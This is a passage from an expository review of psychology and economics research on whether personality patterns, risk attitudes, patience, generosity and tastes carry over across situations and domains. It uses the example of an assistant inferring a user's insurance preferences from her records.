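The slope, which researchers call a situational contingency, expresses an if-then pattern as a number. Someone with a slope of 0.5 works half a point harder for every extra point of work to be done, while someone with a slope of zero works equally hard however much there is to do.

Five such studies covered 952 people and 32,052 reports. People's slopes differed substantially, but the estimates were rough. Their average reliability was 0.47, so more than half of the variation in the estimates was error. Even after the researchers allowed for measurement error, the average correlation between people's slopes at two times a short while apart was 0.43. This suggests that the patterns themselves change, not only the estimates.

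The slopes were only weakly and inconsistently related to personality questionnaire scores, average behavior, happiness and demographics, so an assistant can't work out Denise's signature from her age or a personality test.

In daily life, people also face different situations. Two people may both report a "sociable" evening when one was at a wedding and the other was at a chess club. *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* (Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 62 pictures and 62 first-person videos to show people standardized situations in two online studies, with 622 and 818 participants. People still differed greatly in their reactions to particular situations and in their slopes, meaning how strongly their reactions changed with a characteristic of the situation. But combinations of a personality trait with a characteristic of the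 situation had very small effects. For example, knowing that someone is an introvert does little to predict which situations will affect that person unusually strongly.

Whether a slope from one setting holds in another is especially important for an assistant. Beckmann, Birney and colleagues (2021), in *Personality dynamics at work*, studied 346 professionals from Australian organizations. Participants reported how demanding their current task was, and how conscientious and neurotic (anxious, irritable or upset) they were at that moment. They did this in laboratory-like sessions over two years and during three weeks of their ordinary lives.

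People whose conscientiousness depended more on the demands of the task in the laboratory also tended to show this pattern in ordinary life, with a correlation of 0.34. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.26. The slopes measuring this kind of dependence correlated across laboratory sessions at only 0.17 on average for conscientiousness and 0.29 for neuroticism. Errors in the estimates lower all these figures. If the slopes were about as reliable as those in the five earlier studies, the true correlations between the laboratory and ordinary life would be about 0.72 and 0.55. That assumption is only a guess, because the studies measured different things. Either way, if-then patterns seem to carry over to some extent, but a person's estimated slope in one setting is a weak predictor of their slope in another.

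People who became much more conscientious when tasks got harder were not especially likely to become more anxious as well. In ordinary life, the correlation between the two slopes was 0.01. So the assistant can't assume that someone who is sensitive to one feature of a situation will be sensitive to everything.

### When the same feature has different effects

Features of a situation would be easiest to use if each had the same effect wherever it occurred. Bauditz and colleagues collected daily reports from 1,596 adults, who rated each situation on nine characteristics, including how much duty it involved, how positive it was and how typical it was of their daily lives. Participants also reported who they were with, where they were and what they were doing, so the data can be used to check whether a feature's effect stays the same across these contexts.

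The researchers made 450 comparisons to see whether the link between a characteristic of a situation and a personality state changed with company, place or activity. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 158 (35 percent) were significant. Some links reversed direction. When people were relaxing, they described themselves as less conscientious the more they felt there was work to be done, but when they were working, that feeling went with more conscientiousness. At home, people were more neurotic in situations they found unusual, while in public places and outdoors they were more neurotic in typical ones.

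Duty also went with more extraversion at work but less during social activities. Bauditz and colleagues suggest that conflicting goals explain the difference. Being outgoing at work can help get the job done, but someone with a task to finish at a party has to choose between doing it and socializing.

These reversals count against the simplest version of Mischel and Shoda's idea, because "duty" appears to be too broad to have one effect. "Duty while relaxing" or "duty among friends" might be a better description, but these bring back some of the nominal information that the psychological features were supposed to replace. The people present changed the links most, followed by place and then activity. An assistant may therefore need to store both the psychological meaning of a situation and some of the plain facts, especially who else is present.

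But most of the links did not reverse. How positive or negative a situation felt was linked to people's states in similar ways regardless of where they were or who they were with. The overall set of links was also much the same in the daily reports as in the separate study of students who met online in small groups (correlation 0.89). Many of the effects were small, and with 72,211 reports even small differences can be statistically significant.

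The comparisons also show only that, on average, duty affects people differently at work and at home. They don't show that this difference varies from person to person. Bauditz and colleagues tried to fit models that allowed it to vary, but many failed because some participants rarely reported a particular place or type of company. Participants gave an average of 45 reports each, which was often too few to estimate such detailed individual patterns.

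### How much data a signature takes

The people in the five earlier studies gave about 34 reports each, and their slopes had a reliability of 0.47. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 4.5 times as many reports, which is roughly 150 per person, or five a day for a month.

The camp figures are more daunting. If the two sets of occasions together used all 167 hours of observation, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 380 hours of observation per child for a profile of verbal aggression and about 1,400 for one of prosocial talk. These estimates also assume that the child doesn't change, which is doubtful over such a long period.

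Researchers who want dependable signatures therefore plan to collect a lot of data on a few behaviors. The German Research Foundation's *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables* describes a project by Niclas Kuper that the foundation has funded since 2024. The project covers only five features of social situations and three kinds of behavior, but each of about 525 participants is to give more than 50 reports on social interactions over 18 days, respond to 40 videos and take part in 20 filmed encounters with trained role-players. According to the project description, nearly all earlier work on contingencies relied on a single method, often self-report. This is a serious limitation because someone's habits in filling out rating scales could look like a stable pattern of behavior. The camp study avoided this problem by using trained observers.

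Even a roughly measured signature can improve predictions enough to be useful. In the early questionnaire studies of anxiety, general tendencies accounted for 8 percent of the variation in responses and specific reactions for 17 percent. Forecasts based on perfect knowledge of people's general tendencies would correlate with their responses at √0.08, or 0.28. Adding perfect knowledge of their specific reactions would raise the correlation to √0.25, or 0.50. If the assistant's estimates of specific reactions had a reliability of only 0.47, they would still explain about 8 percent of the variation (0.47 × 17), and the correlation would be 0.40. These figures come from different studies, so the calculation is only an illustration.

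An assistant also doesn't have to learn every pattern from scratch, because people share many of them. In Beckmann and colleagues' data from everyday life, the typical person's conscientiousness rose by 0.30 points for each additional point of task demand. Suppose Denise's own reports give a slope of 0.60 with a reliability of 0.47. A sensible estimate starts from the typical slope and moves 47 percent of the way toward hers, which gives 0.30 + 0.47 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 0.44. With few observations, the estimate would stay close to the typical slope.

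Asking people directly takes much less time than watching them or collecting their reports for weeks. Dutriaux, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM²)*, gave 442 students a list of 80 common behaviors, such as eating vegetables, skipping lectures and making impulsive purchases. The students rated how often they did each one in situations where it was possible, and they differed widely in which behaviors they did regularly. But the researchers mostly compared different behaviors, while a signature describes how one behavior changes from situation to situation. The method also depends on people remembering their own behavior accurately.

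An assistant could use a similar approach by asking Denise what she would do if she stood to lose $50, $500 or $5,000. Her answers might reveal a pattern that would take years to appear in her records. Her restaurant bookings provide 150 observations, but she rarely makes a decision that could cost her thousands of dollars. The patterns that matter most for her insurance plan are therefore among the hardest to learn by watching her.

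## Risk attitudes in money, health, leisure and other domains

Denise's cheap fares and her choice of insurance plan both involve risk, so a general attitude toward risk could connect them. Many economic models assume that people have one. In the standard approach, as Einav and colleagues describe it, each person values wealth in a single way, which determines how cautious they are about every financial gamble. A large literature in psychology and behavioral economics takes nearly the opposite position, that the same person's choices in different contexts have little in common. Researchers have tested both views with questionnaires, gambling tasks and records of real purchases, and their results depend partly on the method they used.

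### The DOSPERT questionnaire

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, introduced a questionnaire that psychologists now call DOSPERT, for "domain-specific risk-taking". Respondents rate how likely they would be to do various risky things. The original version had 40 activities. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, shortened it to 30, with six in each of five domains:

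| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Financial | betting a day's income on a horse race, putting a tenth of a year's income into a new business |
| Health and safety | driving without a seat belt, sunbathing without sunscreen |
| Recreational | camping in the wilderness, bungee jumping |
| Ethical | keeping a lost wallet with $200 in it, passing off someone else's work as one's own |
| Social | disagreeing with an authority figure, moving far away from one's family |

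Blais and Weber found that answers varied about seven times as much within a person as between people. Some of the variation within people may come from the activities themselves, since almost everyone is more likely to go camping than to keep a stranger's wallet.

A domain's name can be misleading. None of DOSPERT's six health and safety activities involves medical care. *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of attitudes to medical risk in the United States, therefore added questions about health care, but concluded that they needed more work before they could reliably measure a medical risk attitude. If Denise's assistant knows that she never wears sunscreen, it knows something about her attitude to "health" in DOSPERT's sense, but this may have little to do with how she would feel about a large hospital bill.

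### How one attitude can lead to different choices

The full questionnaire also has respondents rate how risky each activity seems and how much they would expect to benefit from it. These ratings help separate three reasons for taking a risk. A person may see little danger, expect a large benefit, or be comfortable with the danger they see. Weber and colleagues count only the last as an attitude toward risk, and they measure it by how much a person's willingness to do an activity changes as it seems riskier to that person.

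Frey, Duncan and Weber (2022), in *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, estimated the relationship from the answers of American adults:

willingness = 4.54 + 0.34 × expected benefit − 0.55 × perceived risk

Suppose Denise makes all three ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. She rates a nonrefundable fare at 2 for risk and 5 for benefit, so the equation gives a willingness of 4.54 + 1.70 − 1.10, or 5.14, which is above the midpoint of 4. She rates the high-deductible plan at 6 for risk and 4 for benefit, which gives 4.54 + 1.36 − 3.30, or 2.60. She would probably take the fare and refuse the plan, although the same equation describes both choices. An assistant that concluded from her fares that she likes risk would be mistaking her low estimate of the danger for a willingness to accept danger.

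A colleague with exactly the same attitude as Denise might rate the plan's risk at only 2 because he has savings to cover the deductible. His willingness would then be 4.80.

Frey, Duncan and Weber let the starting value of 4.54 vary from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.51. A two-point difference in perceived risk changes willingness by 1.10, about as much as two standard deviations in the starting value. The personal starting values correlated at 0.70 with a general factor extracted from the same questionnaire. So after accounting for differences in perceived risks and benefits, much of the remaining variation between people was a general tendency. The analysis can't show whether people also differ in how strongly they react to risk, because the researchers used the same two weights for everyone.

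It is also unclear how far the ratings explain people's choices. Someone may rate bungee jumping as safe and rewarding because they already want to do it. But the distinction is useful to an assistant, because perceived risk can rest on a mistaken belief. If Denise wrongly thinks the high-deductible plan has no limit on what she could owe, telling her about the limit might change her choice without changing her preferences.

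### Looking for a general factor

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk taking over a full day. Twenty-two were self-descriptions, including parts of DOSPERT and scales for impulsivity and sensation seeking (the pursuit of new and intense experiences). Nine came from behavioral tasks, most of which paid real money. In one, participants pumped up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if the balloon burst. The other eight were self-reports of how often participants took real risks, such as smoking and gambling.

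These were the average correlations after the researchers controlled for age, sex and city:

| | Self-descriptions | Behavioral tasks | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioral tasks | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported activities | | | 0.18 |

Participants' results hardly agreed from one task to another. The researchers ranked all the participants on each task and then averaged each person's ranks. The averages looked almost as if the ranks had been random. If the tasks had measured one attitude, some people would have ranked consistently high and others consistently low.

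The researchers then looked for a general factor, using a model that splits each score into three parts:

score = *a* × general factor + *b* × specific factor + remainder

The general factor can contribute to every measure, while each specific factor contributes only to a group of related measures, such as those about health or investing. The model treats the factors as uncorrelated. If all the scores and factors have a variance of 1, *a*² is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the general factor, and *b*² is the share that comes from its specific factor.

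The factors explained 31 percent of the variation in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61 percent of the explained variation. The general factor therefore explained 19 percent of all the variation and the specific factors 12 percent, leaving 69 percent unexplained. The general factor contributed to many of the self-descriptions and reported activities but little or nothing to the behavioral tasks.

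Still, the general factor was very stable. When 109 participants repeated the measures after six months, their scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. Individual measures had lower average correlations: 0.68 for self-descriptions, 0.65 for reported activities and 0.46 for tasks.

### Why the domains mattered more in a later study

Frey, Duncan and Weber used a similar model on the DOSPERT answers of 3,123 American adults. The general factor accounted for 15 percent of the total variation and the domain factors for 27 percent (a table in the same document gives 17 and 28 percent). The general factor's share was similar in the two studies, but the specific factors' share was more than twice as large in this one.

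The choice of measures probably explains much of the difference. DOSPERT's designers wanted to tell the domains apart, so they included six questions on each, which gives each domain factor several closely related answers to account for. The earlier study had fewer measures of each domain, and its tasks had little in common with anything else. The balance between general and specific factors therefore depends on which measures researchers include, and neither study gives a ratio that holds for people in general.

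The DOSPERT data do rule out the simplest version of the general view, a single factor with no domains. That model explained only 19 percent of the variation and fit the answers poorly. The six social questions barely correlated with the factor (−0.07 to 0.17). Someone who speaks up about an unpopular issue at work is hardly more likely than anyone else to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. In a model with five domain factors, people's financial scores correlated at 0.55 with their health and safety scores and at 0.39 with their recreational scores.

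A general factor that accounts for 15 percent of the variation produces an average correlation of at most about 0.15 between single answers from different domains. An average of 30 such answers would still be dependable, with a reliability of 0.84. But even if an assistant knew Denise's general factor perfectly, its forecasts would correlate with single answers at only √0.15, or 0.39. Knowing the relevant domain factor perfectly as well would raise this to √0.42, or 0.65, but the assistant can't learn that factor from airfares.

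Questions about whole domains give a more general picture of people's risk attitudes than questions about particular activities. Some participants also rated their willingness to take risks in driving, finance, leisure, work and health, with one question for each. Correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.53, and Frey, Duncan and Weber found the ratings less domain-specific than the factors from their main model. People may rely on a general image of themselves when they have no particular activity in mind. An assistant will probably learn more by asking Denise about a $3,000 deductible than by asking her about "health risks".

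### Self-descriptions, tasks and real activities

The gap between types of measure that Frey, Pedroni and colleagues found among young adults in two cities also appears in much larger data. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 33 long-term survey panels with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. On average, two measures correlated at 0.17. The average was 0.41 between self-descriptions, 0.21 between reported activities, 0.20 between behavioral tasks, and around 0.10 or less between measures of different types.

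The reliability of the measures was 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for tasks. Low reliability reduces correlations, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. If a self-description and a task correlate at 0.10, the usual correction for unreliability gives 0.10 / √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.26, which is still low. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues made a similar correction in their data and found that the gap persisted, though they warned that corrections are untrustworthy when reliability is below 0.70. Bagaïni and colleagues also examined why some pairs of measures agreed better than others. Whether the two measures covered the same domain explained 11 percent of the differences, whether they were of the same type explained 7.5 percent, and reliability explained less than 1 percent.

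The types of measure may capture different things. A behavioral task puts everyone in the same unfamiliar, highly structured situation, usually with small stakes. Participants may differ in arithmetic skill or strategy, and some may form a preference on the spot. Someone answering a general question about risk can think back over many real episodes and give a rough average. Reported activities depend on opportunity as well as attitude, since a person without a car can't drive recklessly. They can also reflect addiction, so the high reliability of smoking reports (0.91, the highest of any domain) isn't evidence that smokers have an unusually stable taste for risk.

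In research on impulsivity, people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioral tasks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues cite this as evidence that self-descriptions don't agree with each other merely because people have a fixed image of themselves. Self-descriptions also correlated more strongly than tasks did with the activities people reported, but people supplied both the self-descriptions and the activity reports, which may have raised the correlation.

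The purchase history an assistant has for Denise resembles the reported activities more than the tasks, because it records real choices but also reflects her budget and opportunities. Short gambling games are less reliable than simple questions and less closely related to the risks people take in their lives, so adding one to the assistant to measure her "true" attitude would be a mistake.

### Does a general attitude predict risky behavior?

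Financial firms often ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, partly to meet legal requirements for selling investments. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, tested how much such a general attitude adds to other information about a person. They surveyed 760 adults, mostly in Sweden, about 19 behaviors, including smoking, gambling, breaking traffic rules, missing deadlines and going without insurance. Participants also completed a general risk scale, single questions about their attraction to risk in six domains, and scales for impulsivity, sensation seeking and other traits.

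The researchers compared 65,536 statistical models, one for every possible combination of predictors. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor of how often people took risks, followed by sensation seeking, attraction to health risks, attraction to social risks, and gender. Each standard deviation increase in impulsivity went with a 0.34 standard deviation increase in risk taking, compared with 0.19 for attraction to health risks. General risk preference predicted risk taking on its own, but it added nothing useful once the other predictors were in the model.

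Attraction to health risks best predicted the group of health behaviors, and attraction to social risks best predicted the group of social behaviors. General risk preference was not a likely predictor of any group. This favors asking about risk in the relevant domain over asking about risk in general.

However, the study is weaker evidence against a general factor than its title may suggest. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues extracted their general factor partly from scales for impulsivity and sensation seeking. By including similar scales as competing predictors, Asp and colleagues may have removed much of what is general about risk taking before they tested the general question, "Are you attracted to risk?" Their results suggest that this is a poor question when better ones are available, but they don't show that risk taking in different domains has nothing in common.

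The sample also limits the conclusions, because the researchers recruited people through acquaintances, Facebook groups and posters, and two-thirds were women. Participants reported their own behavior, and some items, such as putting off work until the last minute, are close to what people usually mean by impulsivity. The behaviors were also so varied that a person's total is hard to interpret. Two people could have the same total because one smokes heavily and the other often argues with the boss.

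### Real choices of insurance and investments

The Alcoa records that Einav and colleagues analyzed can help show how people act when their own money is at stake, which questionnaires and tasks can't settle. The records cover six real decisions by each of 12,752 employees. Employees chose coverage for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and they divided their retirement contributions between safer and riskier funds. Alcoa introduced new benefit options in 2004, so many of that year's choices were fresh decisions.

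The researchers ranked the options in each domain by how much financial risk they left with the employee, then correlated the employees' choices:

| Pair of choices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and retirement investments | 0.06 |

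The average correlation over all 15 pairs was 0.19. Such correlations could arise without any shared attitude toward risk if employees who expected to be ill bought more of several kinds of insurance. But controlling for predicted and actual claims lowered the average in a comparable analysis only from 0.19 to 0.16.

An employee's other five choices together explained 23 percent of the variation in health insurance choices, while age, sex, pay and other personal details explained only 4 percent. Most of that advantage came from the choice of drug coverage, the closest domain, without which the figure fell to 8 percent. For retirement investments, insurance choices explained only 0.4 percent of the variation, while personal details explained 4 percent. An assistant given only Denise's retirement investments would have almost no basis for choosing her insurance, even though both are financial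 decisions with uncertain results.

The link between retirement investments and health insurance was somewhat stronger among employees who seemed more financially sophisticated, though still tiny. The correlation was 0.08 for those who had adjusted their investments during the year and 0.05 for those who hadn't. Perhaps people who pay attention to their investments make fewer mistakes, so their choices reflect their attitudes better.

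The records also show how much the same person's choices can vary within a domain. Health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the company changed the options, correlated at only 0.20, about the same as the average between different domains. From 2004 to 2005, when the options did not change in this way, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90, which Einav and colleagues attribute to inertia, meaning that people kept what they had. Denise's thirty identical fares may likewise be much weaker evidence than thirty separate decisions if she or the assistant simply repeats the last booking.

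### How many people are consistent?

Low correlations don't prove that people's attitudes toward risk change from domain to domain. Suppose 100 people each have one fixed attitude toward risk. Dental coverage is so cheap that everyone buys it except the person who minds risk least. Disability coverage is so expensive that only the person who minds risk most buys it. All 100 people are consistent, but the correlation between the two choices is only about 0.01, because at these prices 98 of them make the same choices despite their different attitudes.

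Einav and colleagues therefore also asked how many employees made choices that a single attitude toward risk could explain. They used an economic model in which people weigh the price of each option against the costs it might leave them to pay. In this model, each choice fits a range of attitudes. Suppose Denise's dental choice fits any risk aversion from 2 to 5 on some scale, and her drug coverage fits any from 4 to 9. Any value from 4 to 5 explains both, so she counts as consistent. If her drug coverage fit only values from 6 to 9, no single attitude could explain both choices.

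The model also includes an adjustment for each domain, which is the same for every employee:

value of an option = expected utility of (wealth − adjustment × out-of-pocket costs − price)

Utility here measures how much a given amount of wealth is worth to the person. An adjustment below 1 means that people choose as if their costs would be lower than they really are, and one above 1 means that they choose as if their costs would be higher. The researchers searched for the adjustments that would make the most employees consistent. With the best ones, about 30 percent of employees were consistent across all six domains. Without any adjustments, only 5 percent were, according to the article's text, or 8 percent, according to its table.

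The best adjustments differed widely, at about 0.5 for health insurance, 0.4 for disability insurance and 1.5 for dental insurance. Employees bought dental coverage as if they overestimated their costs and other coverage as if they underestimated them. The adjustments may reflect mistaken beliefs, the way the company presented the options, or something else about each domain. Whatever the cause, they differ too much for an assistant to set Denise's coverage from her rank among her colleagues alone.

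For the five insurance choices alone, 38 percent of employees were consistent. But 26 percent of employees chose the safest option every time, and a single high level of risk aversion can always account for such choices in the model. Some of them may have been very cautious, while others may have wanted to finish the form quickly. Excluding them leaves only 12 percent of employees whose choices were both mixed and consistent.

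The other 70 percent may still have a general attitude. The model assumes that employees in the same group face the same risks, so someone who bought extra health coverage before an operation could look inconsistent. It also leaves out mistakes and most of what employees owned outside the company. Thirty percent is the most this model could explain with one ranking of attitudes, and a model with better information about each person might explain more.

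### What is general and what is specific

The evidence supports a lasting general tendency that affects many kinds of risk taking. It shows up in how people describe themselves, the activities they report and, within insurance, what they buy. But it mostly describes how willing a person is to take risks compared with others, and it has only a small influence on any one decision. Models that assume each person has the same level of risk aversion in all decisions fit the Alcoa choices badly.

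Much of the predictable variation in risk-taking is specific to a domain, and the same person can take more risks than average in one domain and fewer in another. The 2020 preprint of *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference* sorted participants by their patterns across domains and found four common profiles, which together fit 66 percent of the sample. "Cautious" people took fewer risks than average in most domains, while "daredevils" took more. "Recreational adventurers" were cautious overall but took more risks in leisure. "Financial gamblers", who made up 15 percent of the sample, took more risks with money but fewer with their health, so guessing their attitude to health risks from their investments would be worse than not guessing. The profiles come from a questionnaire, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well they predict behavior.

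Decisions within the same domain can also differ a lot. Sunscreen and hospital bills both concern health, but one survey needed new questions to cover medical care. People's choices about two kinds of disability insurance were much more closely related than their choices about health and dental insurance, and their retirement account choices were almost unrelated to either. An assistant should therefore compare two decisions by what the person could lose, how likely the loss seems and what they would gain, and give little weight to whether both count as "financial".

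*Beyond money*, a study of financial risk taking, raises the question of whether an adviser should suggest riskier investments to a retirement saver who enjoys skydiving. According to its title, risk preferences outside economics help predict financial decisions. The correlation of 0.39 between recreational and financial scores on DOSPERT is consistent with this. But both scores average several answers, and the adviser knows about only one hobby. Skydiving might justify asking the saver a question about risk, but not moving her money into riskier investments.

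Researchers have tested few of the decisions that people will bring to an assistant. *Mapping the Ecology of Risk* lists 100 risky choices that people consider relevant to modern life, including accepting a new job, having children, traveling and telling the truth. According to the paper, there has been little testing of how well measures of risk taking generalize to these choices.

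## Patience, generosity, tastes and values across domains

Buying insurance means paying now for something one may need later, so Denise's assistant might look in her records for signs of patience as well as caution. It could also consult her donations, her playlists or a line in her profile about what matters most to her. Researchers have studied patience and generosity enough to compare them with risk. Most of the correlations are about as low as those for risk, and the high ones usually come from pairs of very similar choices.

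### Patience

Researchers usually measure patience by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. In *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?*, Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) gave 1,308 Americans twelve of these choices, such as $504 now or $524 in a month, and counted how often each person chose to wait. Participants also reported on 36 behaviors with delayed consequences. They answered everything twice, about four and a half months apart.

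Patience about money was significantly related to 20 of the 36 behaviors, but the median correlation, ignoring signs, was only 0.07. Results for single behaviors varied widely:

| Behavior | Correlation with patience about money |
|---|---|
| Paying the credit card balance in full | 0.31 |
| Accumulating wealth | 0.24 |
| Getting dental cleanings | 0.17 |
| Not smoking | 0.12 |
| Flossing | 0.11 |
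| Not overeating | 0.00 |
| Exercising | −0.01 |

Measurement error explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the median only to 0.10. Patience correlated more strongly with combined indexes of behavior, at 0.27 for all the financial behaviors and 0.16 for the health behaviors. But behaviors within a domain were only weakly correlated with each other, averaging 0.09 for finance and 0.07 for health, so one healthy habit barely predicts another.

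Bartels and colleagues also asked 55 experts on time preference to forecast the 36 correlations. The experts had some idea which correlations would be larger, but they tended to guess too high, especially for behaviors that turned out to be unrelated to patience. A designer who relies on intuition may also overestimate how far preferences carry over.

Flossing and saving have many causes besides patience. A purer test asks the same people to choose between sooner and later amounts of different goods. Psychologists often summarize the answers with this equation:

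value today = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

A higher *k* means less patience. If Denise's *k* for money is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 to her today.

*Delay Discounting of Different Outcomes* (Odum et al., 2020) collected 86 correlations, from 38 studies, between people's patience for money and their patience for something else. The average correlation was 0.35, and all but three were positive. The link was strongest for cigarettes and other drugs, where the average probably lies between 0.39 and 0.74. The average probably lies between 0.31 and 0.50 for food and soft drinks, 0.10 and 0.42 for health or freedom, and 0.04 and 0.26 for sex.

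A person can keep the same rank relative to other people across domains even if their level changes. Odum and colleagues found that people were less patient about almost everything else than about money, with an average result that corresponds to a *k* about three times as high. If Denise's *k* for food were 0.03, she would value $100 worth of food in 100 days at only $25 today. An assistant that assumed she was as patient about food as about money would expect her to wait much longer for food than she would.

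Ubfal (2015), in *How General Are Time Preferences?*, found the same combination in a survey of 2,442 people in rural Uganda. Interviewers offered each person a kilo of sugar now or a kilo and a half in a month, then raised the later amount until the person agreed to wait. They repeated this for a list of 19 goods. People's patience for different goods correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, yet on average they were less patient for sugar, meat and green plantains than for money. The correlations may be high partly because every question used the same form and ratios, so a habit of answering a certain way would look like a general preference. Ubfal also cites an experiment in which people's patience about money did not correlate with their patience about effort.

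For an insurance plan, the most relevant comparison is between patience about money and patience about health, which is one of the weaker correlations. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a study by Gretchen Chapman and Arthur Elstein in which patience for money, health and vacations correlated at 0.25 on average. Chapman later made the health and money outcomes equally valuable to each person and compared gains with gains and losses with losses, but the correlations still ranged only from 0.06 to 0.28. Some people show no impatience about their health at all, which no one could tell from a record of their spending.

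Patience also changes with a person's condition. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes an experiment in which 50 students made choices once after eating and once after ten hours without food. Hunger made them much less patient for food and somewhat less patient for money and music downloads. Such effects don't appear in every study. But if Denise orders most of her dinners when she is hungry, those orders may be a poor guide to how patient she is the next morning.

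Measures of self-control, a broader concept than patience, also correlate only weakly with one another. *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (2011) combined 282 samples with 33,564 participants and found an average correlation of 0.27 between questionnaires, tests of delayed gratification and other measures of self-control.

### Generosity

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In a public goods game, each member of a group can contribute to a pool, which the researchers enlarge and divide among the members. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, found a correlation of 0.22 between the two games among 605 Norwegians. Across all the pairs of games they compared there, correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. In other samples,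 the correlation between the dictator and public goods games was 0.31 in the United States, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. The American participants were adults who played online, while the Austrian and Swedish participants were students who played in a laboratory, so the difference may have little to do with nationality.

Reigstad and colleagues consider this evidence of a general willingness to make sacrifices to help others. It could also be a shared reaction to playing games with a researcher's money. To check, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues had 276 people, mostly students in Miami, play several rounds of the dictator game and of a game about trust (*Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, 2018). The participants and people who knew them well also described the participants' altruism, trust and trustworthiness. A general factor from the games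 was moderately related to both sets of descriptions. So the games measure something that other people notice in daily life.

People's choices in social-preference games are a weak guide to particular acts of generosity. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 people in London play seven such games. When participants left a later session, a research assistant asked each of them for one kind of help, such as carrying boxes downstairs, lending a phone or giving to a charity. Of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and these responses, one was statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. But the groups were small. Even in the largest, with 73 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.23 to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a weak relationship. Their 2019 meta-analysis found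 an average correlation of 0.14 between such games and behavior outside the laboratory.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, asked whether a more realistic game would predict better. They started with a standard dictator game and added features of a real charity collection one at a time. A few days after playing, participants walked across a campus square with €15 in their pockets, and a woman with a bucket asked them to donate. Weeks later, they received an email about opportunities to volunteer. These were the correlations:

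| Decision in the laboratory | Donation in the square | Interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing €5 with another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Sharing €5 with a charity | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Sharing €5 with a charity after earning it | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Handing earned coins to a collector with a bucket | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The largest improvement came when participants had to earn the money. People may readily give away money a researcher has just given them, even if they rarely give away their own.

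The correlation of 0.65 is high, but the last version was almost the same as the situation in the square, down to the collector's opening words, so it shows how well a choice predicts a near repetition of itself. The same decision did not predict interest in volunteering. Among the 366 participants with complete data, even the real donations correlated with interest in volunteering at only 0.02. This may be partly because the researchers measured interest by clicks on links in the email, and more than 60 percent of people never clicked. Donating also takes money, while volunteering takes time, which a student with little money may have plenty of.

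### Tastes in music, films and books

Even within one medium, a label such as "likes metal" leaves out much of a person's taste. *You don't know a person('s taste)*, a study of 1,749 listeners, divided the fans of each of five genres into groups with different tastes in that genre's sub-genres and styles. An assistant that knows only which genre a person likes may therefore choose the wrong song.

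Age may be one reason taste in one medium seems to predict taste in another. In the same study, fans of electronic dance music were 37 years old on average, and people who didn't like it were 52. If younger people also prefer certain films, dance music fans will be more likely to enjoy those films, even if no individual's taste carries over. An assistant that knows Denise's age could then make the same guess about her taste in films without her playlists.

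Personality could also link a person's preferences across media. *Acoustic Features Influence Musical Choices Across Multiple Genres* describes a study in which more than 200 students kept diaries of their reading, radio listening, television viewing and moviegoing. Students who were more open to experience read more for pleasure and watched less television. But the diaries measured how much time students spent on each medium, and two people who both read every evening may still have no favorite author in common.

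Neither study compared people's tastes in music with their tastes in films or books. That would require the same people's ratings in each medium and a way to describe works in all three, such as by how sad, fast or complicated they are. Researchers would also have to compare people of similar ages. Without such data, an assistant has no good estimate of how well a person's taste in music predicts their taste in books.

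### Why one value can lead to opposite choices

Tastes may be too concrete to carry over, so an assistant might do better to record Denise's values. According to *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, people who cooperated more in economic games, where they divided small sums with strangers, also tended to hold more progressive views on the environment, welfare and other economic issues. But these views are opinions, and an assistant has to predict choices.

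Concrete survey questions seem to predict behavior better than general ones. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) found that university students' answers to questions about a hypothetical version of a game predicted how they played it for money. The students, who were in Tehran, also described themselves in general terms, but those descriptions predicted their play only for altruism.

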